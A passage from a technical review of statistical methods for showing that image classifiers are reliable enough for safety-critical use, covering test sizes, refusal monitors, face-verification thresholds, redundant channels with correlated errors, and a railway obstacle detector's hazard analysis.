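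Wiesbrock explains why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. He therefore requires test data to be complete, with every important kind of input, and representative, with each kind in its true proportion. Ordinary software testing requires only completeness, and common methods that choose combinations evenly to save effort produce test data that is not representative.

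There are too many combinations of properties to assign each a probability by hand, so the modeller gives a distribution for each property (for example, 40% of lines carry freight) and describes the links between properties in simple terms (for example, faster lines have gentler curves). An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. A tester can draw random scenes from the model and turn them into images with a simulator, which avoids much of the cost of collecting and labelling photographs.

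In principle, the modeller should keep dividing the domain until the system's failure rate is about the same for all inputs in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation is better than none.

The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. If p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and p is the rate the developer expects, the number of random test images must be at least

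n = [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z₁ depends on the permitted chance of rejecting a good classifier, and z₂ on the permitted chance of accepting a bad one. If both chances are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645. With p₀ = 10^-5 and p = 5 × 10^-6, the test needs about 3.2 million images, more than ten times as many as the zero-failure test. However, a classifier with half the permitted error rate passes this test 95% of the time, compared with 22% for the zero-failure test.

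In a much stricter example, Wiesbrock considers a system that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. He supposes that it misses people with light skin at a rate of 10^-10 and people with dark skin at 2 × 10^-8. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10^-8 and the system appears to meet the requirement. He argues that the limit must apply to each group separately. By the same formula, each group would need about 3.2 billion test images.

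The model can also correct existing test results by weighting each kind of image by its frequency in use. In the earlier example of low sun, the test set contained about three pictures taken into the sun when it should have contained 300. If the classifier labels all three correctly, the weighted number of errors is still zero, but three correct answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 63%. Since these images make up one in 1,000 in use, they could add up to 6.3 × 10^-4 to the error rate. The model makes it possible to calculate this contribution, which the overall score does not show. Testing about 600 such pictures without an error would reduce it to at most 5 × 10^-6.

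Wiesbrock reports that a railway research project used an early version to generate test scenes, and he leaves an in-depth trial on a real AI system to future work. His experiments with colleagues suggest that even a rough probability model gives better test results than choosing combinations with equal probability, but they do not show that such a model is accurate enough to support a claim of 10^-5.

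### The uncertainty in rare inputs

The main objection to all of these models is that they replace uncertainty about the classifier with uncertainty about the profile. Rare inputs can account for most of the error rate, as in the three-cell example, and their shares are the hardest to estimate. If a kind of image appears three times in 300,000, its estimated share is 10^-5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-5. If the classifier always fails on such images, its error rate is at least their share, so this sample cannot show whether it meets a 10^-5 target.

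Combinations of conditions are even harder to estimate. Wiesbrock points out that storms and lightning often occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of images. If they were independent, both would appear in one image in 10,000. If half of all lightning occurred during storms, both would appear in one in 200, or 50 times as often. The separate figures for storms and lightning are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how the modeller describes the link between them. Wiesbrock's railway example leaves out some links, such as the tendency of cars to slow down near a level crossing.

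Dong and colleagues reply that data for the profile need no manual labels, which makes them much cheaper to collect than test images. A system can also keep recording images in operation and update the profile as conditions change. An assessor can allow for the remaining uncertainty by using the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of each rare kind of image. These measures work for kinds of image that the developers know about.

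The cautious choice is to put all inputs that the reliability model leaves out into one extra cell with a failure probability of 1. That cell must then account for less than 10^-5 of inputs in real use. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 independent images from real use, none of which fall in the extra cell. Checking whether an image falls in that cell may be quicker than labelling it, but the developer still has to collect as many random images as the zero-failure test requires.

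## Strict thresholds and refusing doubtful images

A developer who can't lower a network's total error rate can still make its most dangerous error rarer. The developer can set a stricter threshold, so that the system needs more evidence before it gives the answer that could do harm, but this causes more harmless mistakes. The developer can also let the system refuse to answer when an image looks doubtful. Both methods work with an existing network. In face verification, a strict threshold can reduce one kind of error to about one in a million.

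### Trading one error for another

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does when it compares a traveller with the passport picture. A network gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the system accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. In a false match, the system accepts photographs of two different people, and in a miss, it rejects two photographs of the same person. Operators set the threshold high because a false match at a passport gate can let an impostor through, while a miss only sends an honest traveller to an officer.

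Suppose the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 7.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the lower centre gives a false-match rate of 10^-6 and a miss rate of 0.3%. Lowering the false-match rate to 10^-7 raises the miss rate to 1.1%. A threshold halfway between the centres gives about 9 × 10^-5 for both errors, so no threshold brings both below 10^-5. A target for one kind of error is easier to meet than a target for all errors. Most travellers are honest, so a gate with a false-match rate of 10^-6 would still make about three errors per 1,000 travellers.

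### Face verification at one false match in a million

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of face verification. The test was formerly part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test and is now part of the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Developers can submit algorithms at any time, and they had submitted more than 350 by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. An algorithm from Iris ID, which ranked 112th on photographs from border crossings, missed 1.08% of same-person pairs at a false-match rate of 10^-6.

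The leading algorithms have lower miss rates. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* listed the best miss rates in August 2020 as 0.25% to 0.35%, at a false-match rate of 10^-6 for visa photographs and 10^-5 for police mugshots. The 2020 and 2026 figures come from different kinds of photograph, so they don't show how much the technology has improved. In all of these results, the false-match rate is 10^-5 or lower, and the miss rate is at least 250 times that level.

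These figures depend heavily on the photographs. Ben Su, co-founder of AIH Technology, objected in 2020 that visa pictures and mugshots come from sources that control lighting, blur and camera angle, and that accuracy drops on uncontrolled photographs. NIST has separate categories for some harder cases, such as mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and visa pictures with the head turned by 45 degrees or more. The same threshold can give different error rates on different photographs, so a false-match rate of 10^-6 in one category can't be assumed for another.

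The same threshold can also give different error rates for different groups of people. NIST examined this in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), using nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. An annex breaks miss rates down by 24 countries of birth, by sex, and by age above or below 45. As in Wiesbrock's railway example, the average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group is much higher.

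### Why pairs of faces are plentiful

Testers can measure such low false-match rates because a fairly small set of photographs makes many pairs. If n photographs each show a different person, they make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 776 photographs are enough for 300,000 pairs. Testers also don't have to label the pairs by eye, since the people's identities are already on record.

However, the pairs are not independent, because each of the 776 photographs appears in 775 of them. One blurred photograph that the network scores as similar to many faces can cause hundreds of false matches. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, the 776 photographs would give 388 pairs, and 300,000 pairs would take 600,000 people. NIST's 8 million people would make about 4 million separate pairs. At a false match rate of 10^-6, these would contain about four false matches, which is enough to establish the order of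 magnitude, so the measurement doesn't depend entirely on counting the same faces many times.

Pairing strangers at random may still make the test too easy. Two random people often differ in sex or age, but someone using a borrowed passport would pick one whose photo looks like them. The false-match rate for such impostors could be much higher than 10^-6.

An image classifier with many categories has no such supply of easy tests. It labels one image at a time, so 776 labelled photographs provide 776 tests, and someone has to establish the right label for each. It also has no single threshold that makes every dangerous error rarer. With 1,000 categories, each image has 999 possible wrong labels, and making the classifier less likely to answer "wolf" makes it more likely to answer something else.

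An error target can cover only one kind of error if the safety function needs just two answers and one of them is safe. For example, a train's obstacle detector could report an empty track only when its score for that answer is very high. To show that it misses at most one obstacle in 100,000, the developer would still need to test it on about 300,000 independent images of obstacles without a miss. The strict threshold would also cause false alarms. If 1% of empty-track images triggered one, a detector checking ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

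### How many errors a monitor must catch

Refusing doubtful images can help a classifier with any number of categories. A monitor is a program that judges whether to trust each answer and blocks the ones it doubts. Coverage is the share of images that still get an answer. The residual error rate is the share of all presented images that get a wrong answer. If the classifier's error rate is ε and the monitor catches a share c of the errors, then

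residual error rate = ε × (1 − c).

If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, the monitor has to catch 99.9% of the errors to reduce the rate to 10^-5. The record MNIST ensemble, with nine errors in 10,000 images, would need a monitor that catches 98.9% of its errors, and EVA-02 on ImageNet would need 99.99%. Refusing images at random doesn't help much, because it removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A classifier with an error rate of 1% would have to refuse 99.9% of all images at random to reach 10^-5.

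A monitor also doesn't reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches 99.9% of errors, a developer has to test it on about 3,000 errors and see it catch them all. If the classifier errs once in 100 images, collecting those errors takes about 300,000 labelled images, as many as the zero-failure test requires. The developer could collect errors faster from harder images, but would then have to show that the monitor catches ordinary errors equally well.

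The simplest monitor uses the probability the network assigns to its answer, often called its confidence, and refuses the image if this is below a threshold. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a way to set such a threshold with a guarantee, under the name selective classification. The developer sets the maximum error rate among answered images, and the method searches for a threshold that meets it at a chosen level of statistical confidence while refusing as few images as possible. For a limit of 10^-5, this takes at least 300,000 answered images with no errors, and more if the developer tries several thresholds. If the classifier refuses half of the images, the developer has to label twice as many.

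The guarantee doesn't ensure that a useful threshold exists. Neural networks can be wrong with very high confidence, especially on images unlike those in training. If the classifier errs on 1% of images and more than one in 1,000 of those errors has the highest possible confidence, only a threshold that refuses every image would keep wrong answers to 10^-5 of all images.

### What monitors have caught

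*SafetyCage*, by Johnsen and Remonato, describes a monitor that uses the network's internal activity instead. For each category, it first records the activity of the network's internal units on training images that the network labelled correctly. When the network labels a new image, the monitor measures how far the activity is from the usual pattern for the assigned category and flags the answer if the distance is large. On a small MNIST classifier that made 196 errors in 10,000 images, it caught 117 of the errors and missed 79. It also flagged 526 correct answers.

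The cut-off for this result came from a statistical model in which the activity follows a bell curve. By that model, SafetyCage should have flagged about one correct answer in 43 billion, but it flagged one in 19. A tiny probability calculated by a monitor is therefore not evidence of a tiny error rate until someone has checked it on labelled images. Johnsen and Remonato also appear to have picked the cut-off that scored best on the same test images, so the result may slightly overstate SafetyCage's performance.

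In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compared monitors that check the input, the network's confidence, or both. They tested three image networks and three classifiers for tabular data, and deliberately made the tests difficult. For the image tests, they rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30% of the pictures. For the tabular tests, they removed some types of fault or attack from the training data but left them in the test data.

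The same group had earlier built a monitor called SPROUT, which combines nine measures of doubt, such as whether a second classifier agrees. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, trained it on the right and wrong answers of eight classifiers on 29 data sets, then tested it on four others. The table shows results from all three studies. STL-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, MetroPT contains records of air and oil leaks, and SDN20 contains records of network traffic.

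| Monitor | Classifier and data | Error rate without monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers lost | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCage, best overall score | Small network, MNIST | 1.96% | 60% | 5.4% | 0.79% |
| SafetyCage, more cautious | Small network, MNIST | 1.96% | 93% | 28% | 0.14% |
| Confidence check | AlexNet, STL-10 | 40.8% | About 50% | 14% | About 20% |
| Input and confidence checks | AlexNet, STL-10 | 40.8% | 66% | 43% | 13.9% |
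| Input check | Decision trees, MetroPT | 12.6% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Input and confidence checks | Decision trees, MetroPT | 12.6% | 99.6% | 18% | 0.05% |
| SPROUT | Logistic regression, SDN20 | 22.6% | 100% | 0.01% | None observed |

On images, the lowest residual error rate in the table is 0.14%, or 140 times the target, and reaching it required refusing more than a quarter of the correct answers. The record MNIST ensemble has a lower error rate of 0.09% without refusing anything, so using a better network reduced errors more than adding a monitor to a weaker one. SafetyCage also needs a fairly good classifier. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right only 49% of the time, it did no better than random guessing.

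The results on tabular data are much better. On MetroPT, the input check refused nearly all the wrong answers and very few correct ones. SPROUT left no errors on SDN20 and refused 22.64% of the records, barely more than the classifier got wrong. However, eight classifiers produced 1.8 million results across all four data sets. If they produced equal shares, each had about 225,000, and even with no errors, that many results would support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 1.3 × 10^-5. The SDN20 test alone had fewer results. SPROUT's developers also describe its residual errors on MNIST as extremely close to zero, but their chart has bars that reach 40%, so 10^-3 and 10^-5 would look the same on it. They did not test deep networks designed for images.

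A confidence threshold that suits one classifier can be useless for another. When Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues refused every answer with a confidence below 0.8, one classifier refused 62% of its inputs and another refused 0.05%. They got more even results by setting a separate threshold for each classifier, so that each refused about 15% of a validation set. This makes the refusal rate predictable, but the share of errors caught still has to be measured.

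### Monitors on unfamiliar images

A monitor learns from examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar images for the same reasons as the classifier it checks. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 data sets based on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The data sets added new categories, noise, severe camera faults, changes such as snow and fog, or adversarial perturbations. One monitor checked the input image, another the network's internal activity, and the third the network's confidence. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

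The researchers scored the monitors on a scale where 1 means always right, 0 means guessing and −1 means always wrong. The monitor that checks input images scored 0.81 on traffic signs with heavy snow but −0.28 with heavy fog. When the researchers mixed unfamiliar Belgian signs with the German ones used in training, the confidence monitor flagged every Belgian sign, but also 99% of the German ones. On ordinary images, the German sign classifier scored 0.96 alone but only between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors blocked so many correct answers.

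These tests used a small classifier with about 100,000 parameters, so newer networks and monitors may do better. The difference between snow and fog would still matter, because a developer can't assume that a monitor tested in one condition will work in another. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of errors in clear weather but only half of them in fog. If one image in 1,000 shows fog and the classifier mislabels 20% of those, fog alone adds 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10^-4 to the residual error rate, ten times the 10^-5 target.

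### Thresholds chosen after the test

A tester can run the test first and then choose a threshold that removes every dangerous error in it, instead of fixing the threshold beforehand and seeing if the system passes. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills, where the dangerous error is letting a minor buy a restricted product. The tester sets the threshold just above the highest age the software estimates for any minor in the test, then reports how many adults would still pass without a manual check.

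They trained each of two network designs three times. With 60 photographs of minors, between 40% and 59% of adults passed. With 1,550 photographs, the threshold was higher and only 5% to 35% passed. By the zero-failure rule, the upper limit on the share of minors who get through is then about 0.2%, or 190 times the 10^-5 target. Adding photographs can raise the threshold but cannot lower it, so very few adults might pass in a test with 300,000 minors.

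Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make a system look more reliable than it would if the threshold were fixed beforehand. Every system, however poor, passes when the threshold is chosen afterwards, so the absence of errors isn't evidence of reliability. The threshold also has no safety margin, because it is only just high enough for the hardest photograph in the test.

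The statistical limit can survive this if the threshold is the only thing the tester adjusts. For n independent photographs and an age estimator fixed beforehand, the probability that the true error rate at the new threshold exceeds x is

(1 − x)^n,

which is the same expression as in the zero-failure rule. A threshold set this way is therefore a narrow exception to the principle that test images must play no part in tuning. Its true error rate still exceeds the limit in 5% of such tests, whereas a developer who fixed a very cautious threshold in advance would almost never exceed it.

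The limit is too optimistic if the tester also uses the same photographs to make other choices. For example, a shop that tests six networks and buys the one that lets the most adults through will tend to pick one whose threshold came out too low by chance. Choosing between classifiers on one test set creates the same bias.

Removing difficult photographs has a similar effect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show why testers are tempted to do this. They used 215 photographs of people aged 6 to 17, whose ages about 30 people had estimated. The highest average estimate was 43, for someone listed as six years old, evidently because of a mistake in the records. Without that photograph, the threshold would fall from 43 to 29. Correcting the record is justified, but they would also discard poor-quality photographs unless similar ones are likely in use, and move those that people find too hard into a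 separate, stricter test. If a shop's camera takes such pictures, the main test will understate the error rate.

### When a system can refuse safely

An age classifier at a till can easily refuse to decide because a shop assistant can check the customer's age instead. Traditional railway systems can also handle refusals. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues explain that these systems expect regular messages from each component and treat a component as faulty if it sends none for many cycles. A few refusals in a row can trigger a safe state in which the component stops. A car might brake after a refusal, or ignore one unreadable traffic sign if it can read the sign a moment later. Aerospace systems cannot stop, so an aircraft needs another way to continue without the answer.

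Even where stopping is possible, frequent refusals are a problem. SafetyCage at its best overall setting refused 6.4% of the MNIST images. At that rate, a classifier processing ten camera images a second would refuse one about every 1.6 seconds. The system could wait for five refusals in a row before stopping. Such runs would be rare if refusals were independent, but successive frames look alike, and a patch of fog could cause refusals for minutes.

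The fallback can also fail. If the system refuses a share φ of images and the fallback causes harm in a share h of those cases, refusals add φ × h to the rate of harmful outcomes. With φ at 6.4%, h has to be below 1.6 × 10^-4 to keep the total under 10^-5, even if the classifier makes no errors on the images it answers. A person who gets 1% of the refused images wrong would add 6.4 × 10^-4. People may well do worse, since the monitor passes them the hardest images.

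Where refusal isn't possible, a system could replace the doubtful answer. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) uses one small program to detect likely errors and another to judge whether the error is dangerous, such as calling a malignant growth benign. If both checks are positive, the system switches to the most probable label in the opposite category (here, malignant).

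On skin lesions, this reduced confusions between benign and malignant by 34.1%, to 9.6% of images. On prostate tissue, it reduced them by 12.6%, to 7.9%. These remaining error rates are about 10,000 and 8,000 times the 10^-5 target. On pet photographs, the developers trained the classifier on a public collection and tested it on new images from the web, and confusions between cats and dogs fell by only 7.7%.

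Replacing an answer is riskier than refusing one, because a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a dangerous error. About half of the answers that the first program flagged on the prostate images were correct. A hospital could limit this danger by allowing changes only from benign to malignant, which would reduce missed cancers but would also lead to more unnecessary follow-up tests.

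## Combining several classifiers or sensors

A monitor based on a network's own confidence can't catch a mistake the network makes with full confidence. A second classifier or sensor might catch it, because it can give a different result for the same scene. A system that uses both misses an obstacle only if both miss it, so it can be far more reliable than either alone. The gain in reliability depends on how often the two fail for the same reason.

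### Multiplying small error rates

Suppose a car has two detection channels and brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss too, such as glare or dark clothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared misses have a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^-5, and chance overlaps among the rest add about 10^-6. The system then misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, eleven times as many as before. Improving the channels also helps less than it would if their misses were independent. If each channel missed only one pedestrian in 10,000 and still shared 1% of its misses, the system's miss rate would fall about elevenfold, to 10^-6,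 instead of a hundredfold.

Safety standards let developers split a requirement between redundant components. Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard, a developer can replace one level D requirement with two level B requirements on separate components, or with one at level C and one at level A. Each component must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone, and the developer has to show that the two are sufficiently independent. The split allows a less strict development process for each component but doesn't change the limits on random hardware failures. It therefore doesn't justify multiplying two classifiers' error rates.

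A fault tree can show that two data sources need to be independent. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén describe an imaginary "Smart Eye" that uses neural networks to find runway lights and markings for a pilot landing in fog. Showing the pilot a wrongly identified object could cause a crash, so they set a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour. The system compares each object with a stored map of the runway, and in their fault tree the pilot sees a wrong object only if the network errs and the map data are also corrupt or out of date. For this to work, they require the network's position data and the map to come from different sources. They assign no failure rates to this tree, and the rates in their other tree are fictitious.

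### What redundancy could save in testing

Redundancy also seems to avoid the need for 300,000 test images. If two independent channels must together fail at most once in 100,000 images, each may fail about three times in 1,000, because 0.0032 × 0.0032 is about 10^-5. By the zero-failure rule, about 950 error-free images support that rate for one channel. To have 95% confidence in both results at once, the developer would need about 1,170 images per channel, which is still less than 1% of the number needed for the direct test.

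In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) asked whether this saving could make it possible to prove that automated cars are safer than human drivers. They started from the rate of road deaths in Germany in 2019, about one per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable scenario, the car must be ten times safer than people, its perception system may account for half of the permitted risk, and testers label one frame every ten metres. A test with no errors would then need 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them at the minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

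The requirement falls to 52 million frames with two independent channels and to 1.5 million with three. Gottschalk and colleagues multiply failure probabilities per kilometre, so two misses anywhere in the same kilometre count as a joint failure. Multiplying probabilities per frame would reduce the two-channel requirement to about 5 million frames.

They then drop the assumption of independence. Let p be the error rate of each channel and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. The joint error rate is

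p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

For small p, this is close to p² + ρp. When p is much smaller than ρ, the second term dominates, and the joint rate is about ρ times each channel's own rate. The table applies the formula to a joint target of 10^-5.

| Correlation between errors | Highest error rate allowed per channel | Error-free images per channel, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10^-3 | 950 |
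| 0.01 | 9.2 × 10^-4 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 30,000 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 × 10^-5 | 75,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 180,000 |

For the much stricter driving target, a correlation of just 0.01 limits the reduction in the number of frames needed to a factor of 100, leaving 15 billion. Accounting for separate tests of the two channels raises this to 37 billion.

All these savings assume that the tester already knows the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a joint target of 10^-5, their formula gives about 270,000 images. As with a monitor, the evidence has to come from errors, which are rare. Showing that the car's two channels share at most 1% of their misses takes about 300 misses by one channel, and collecting those takes about 300,000 images.

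Redundancy can therefore make a system much safer without making its safety much easier to prove. To make the proof easier, a developer needs other grounds for believing the channels fail independently, such as a physical reason why the same conditions can't make both fail.

### How often classifiers make the same mistakes

Recent measurements give little reason to assume that classifiers err independently when given the same image. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that several models all misclassified the same 823 photographs of skin lesions. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, chance would have produced between zero and three such images. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the images themselves, biases in training, or shared training data and designs.

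Classifiers with very different designs can still make the same errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten classifiers that label each pixel of an image recorded at many wavelengths of light. The four most accurate came from four different design families, yet their errors overlapped more (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the average for all pairs (0.47). In one training run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and all ten got 1,156 of those wrong in each of five runs. Nearly all the pixels that every classifier misclassified belonged to two categories. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so these counts overstate the number of independent failures.

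*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between the errors of two neural networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary photographs. Shared errors may become more common as classifiers improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models. That study used text questions, so it is only indirect evidence about images, but a similar pattern would not be surprising, because once classifiers get all the easy images right, their remaining errors are on images that are hard for all of them.

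People may provide more independence than a second network. Researchers measure agreement in errors with a score called error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance. If the observers have equal error rates, κ equals the correlation ρ. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test on unusual images, the score between people and networks ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A human backup with even the lowest of these correlations would reduce the joint error rate to no less than about 15% of each observer's own rate.

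Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make the errors of paired networks independent. They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and CIFAR-10, varying the training images, network design and random starting values. When both networks used the same training images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Separate training images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the design or starting values made almost no difference.

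They also trained networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes as each other. A mild penalty raised a pair's accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Five ordinarily trained networks were each wrong on about 9% of the letters, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six images in a million.

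Their networks were small, with error rates of 9% to 34%, so the correlations may not carry over to networks that err once in 1,000 images. Wrong labels can also inflate the measured correlation, because two networks that both give the right answer to a mislabelled image appear to share an error. This may partly explain why the correlation was between 0.99 and 1 in the eighth of the images on which a pair of networks was most certain. Where those errors are real, a second network of this kind offers no protection against the first one's most confident mistakes.

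### Where the doubt about independence began

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program to the same specification and the system compares the results. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with independently written programs. Their experiment challenged the assumption of independence by showing that separately produced versions can fail together, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) attributes such shared errors to the common specification and to inputs that are difficult for everyone. For image classifiers, the close equivalents are shared training labels and ambiguous photographs.

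*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight–Leveson test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, each run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the total of about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a far better record than any image classifier has on the public test sets.

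### Different sensors

Giving each channel different information is more promising than giving two networks the same picture. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simple version of this with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. Each of five networks saw the digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Based on the lowest correlations they found, they estimate that redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten. They point out that the results do not apply directly to a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), which differ from each other much more than five views of one object do.

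*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings, because the sensors then no longer form independent channels. It recommends separate channels, such as one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. If mud covered the camera lens, the radar and lidar channel would still work.

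Even separate sensors can share failures. Low sun may blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that are not confined to one sensor. A software delay can corrupt data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor still appears to be working.

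*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that counting sensors can also overstate redundancy, because different sensors often cover different parts of the task. A radar can back up a camera in detecting a car ahead, but it can't read the colour of a traffic light, so the camera is the only channel for that task.

### The freight-train obstacle detector

The obstacle detector that Peleska and colleagues use as their example is one of the few redundant image systems with a published hazard rate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) published the rate in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. The hazard is a report of a clear track when an obstacle is present. They set a limit of 10^-7 such events per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, arguing that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

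The detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel runs a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The two channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A voter compares their results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. A second voter compares the three modules and stops the train unless they agree. If everything except the image analysis works, the train fails to react only when all six channels miss the obstacle.

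Gleirscher and colleagues calculated the hazard rate in several steps:

1. They drew a fault tree of the ways one module could miss an obstacle, including sensor faults, voter faults and simultaneous errors in both channels.
2. They turned the module into a Markov model, which lists its possible states and the probability of moving from one to another.
3. They ran a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state, and obtained the module's probability of a miss as a function of the two channels' error rates.
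4. They cubed this probability for the three modules and multiplied it by the number of obstacles per hour.

They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or degraded image data occurs twice a day. Sensor and voter faults made little difference, so a module's probability of a miss was close to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. One module alone would therefore fail 1.3 × 10^-4 times an hour, by Peleska and colleagues' corrected figure. For all three, the result is

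(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour,

about 290 times below the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the detector is already certifiable for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as its only sensors.

The main inputs are assumptions or estimates, not measurements on this detector. The 4% is illustrative, chosen in light of published reports of at least 2% for current channels. Peleska and colleagues estimated the values for the basic faults and report that railway experts confirmed them as plausible. The two events a day and the independence of the six channels are also assumptions. The model checker correctly calculates what follows from these inputs but adds no evidence about them, and a developer can put in better values later.

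The result shows that a system could meet a strict hourly limit with poor classifiers if they fail independently. It is not evidence that the neural network itself has a low error rate, since the network's assumed miss rate is 4%, which is 4,000 times 10^-5.

### If the train's channels fail together

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels are independent. A program identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains or redesigns the network.

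This test seems to measure the wrong thing, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and so could fail the test by working properly. Two channels that rely on different pixels could pass and still both miss a person in dark clothing at dusk. Comparing the channels' misses would be more informative, and would take fairly few images for one pair of channels because their assumed error rates are high. Among 10,000 independent obstacle images, two channels with 4% error rates would both miss about 16 if their errors were independent, and about 112 if the correlation between their errors were 0.25.

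They acknowledge that bad weather could make the channels fail together, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its camera images have become blank or noisy and to stop the train. That is plausible for dense fog, but light fog or dusk could hide an obstacle without making the image look faulty.

The next table shows how the hazard rate changes with the assumption about shared misses. Every row uses the same 4% error rate and two events a day.

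| Assumption about misses | Probability that all six channels miss | Hazard rate per hour | Multiple of the SIL 3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 4.1 × 10^-9 | 3.4 × 10^-10 | 0.003 |
| Correlation of 0.25 within each module, modules independent | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of 0.6 within each module, modules independent | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 12 |
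| All six share 1% of their misses | 4.0 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 330 |
| All six share every miss | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10^-3 | 33,000 |

A correlation of 0.25 inside the modules, about what Gottschalk and colleagues found for different views of a digit, would use up the entire safety margin. Causes that defeat all six channels matter even more, because they could account for at most one in about 33,000 of a channel's misses without exceeding the limit. Since all six channels use cameras and look at the same stretch of track, claiming such a low share would need strong evidence. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. Those sensors would probably help most in conditions that defeat only cameras.

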